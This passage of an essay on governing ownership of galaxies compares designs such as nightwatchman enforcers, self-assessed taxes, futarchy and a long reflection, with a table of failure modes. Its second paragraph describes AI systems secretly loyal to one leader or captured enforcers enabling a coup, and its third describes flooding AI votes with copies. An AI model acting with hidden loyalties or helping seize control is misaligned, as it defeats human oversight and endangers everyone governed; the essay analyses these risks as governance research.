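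The first reply fits poorly with a ban on doomsday weapons. The enforcers' main job would be to keep such weapons from everyone, which would remove the threat that was supposed to restrain rulers. The second reply involves an enforcer that could bargain for its own interests, which is what Forethought hopes to rule out. A nightwatchman is also meant to have uncontested dominance in its star system. Goldstein and Salib can point out that no dominant institution has ever existed, but this design would deliberately create one, and past constitutions offer little evidence about how to restrain it.

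Somebody could also take control of the enforcers before any safeguards took effect. Forethought describes how AI systems might be loyal to one leader, or have loyalties that nobody could detect. It suggests buying military AI from several suppliers, having several branches of government oversee it, and building systems that refuse to help with a coup. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* doubts that a company's board would restrain whoever controlled its AI, since that person might well have designed the board.

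Elections could fail too. If every AI had a vote, anyone who could afford enough computers could run enough AIs to form a majority and rewrite the list. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI systems that exist to serve one person, because they would only duplicate that person's vote. But whoever decided which systems those were could then choose who votes.

Safeguards look most convincing to me for taxes, leases and shared spending, because people can notice and correct mistakes in these. They look weakest for the enforcers that guard against vacuum decay, which have to act before any harm is visible and must not be overpowered. That is a good reason to give those enforcers as few other jobs as possible. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen might also collect taxes and spend the money on public goods. It would be safer to leave taxing and spending to governments that can be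 voted out, even if some owners then avoided paying.

A civilisation could combine several of these designs, for instance by reflecting first, then sending out minimal enforcers and taxing only titles to lifeless galaxies. The table shows how each design, used alone, would handle six kinds of failure.

| Design | Wasteful races | Cruelty by owners | Experiments that destroy everything | Poor aims | Unfair first division | Abuse by the authority |
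|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal authority | Prevents them by controlling launches | Stops the worst, if it can define it | Prevents them if inspection almost never fails | Little effect | No effect | Serious risk, since enforcers dominate every system |
| Stratified utopia | Fewer between groups that want different regions | No effect | No effect | Gives room to several aims | Depends on how groups divide the outer shells | Serious risk if firewalls hide the truth |
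| Self-assessed tax | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Shares the revenue, but favours rich buyers | Moderate risk from forced sales |
| Expiring or gradual titles | Fewer, unless tenants burn fuel before they leave | No effect | No effect | Leaves time to learn | Allows later corrections | Moderate risk from whoever reassigns titles |
| Futarchy | Helps if the measure counts waste | Helps if the measure counts the victims | Fails, because nobody could collect on a bet | Depends on the voters | Depends on the voters | Depends on who defines the measure |
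| Long reflection | Postpones them if someone can stop launches | No effect | No effect unless it includes a ban | Addresses them directly | Postpones the division | Serious risk if the guardians won't step down |
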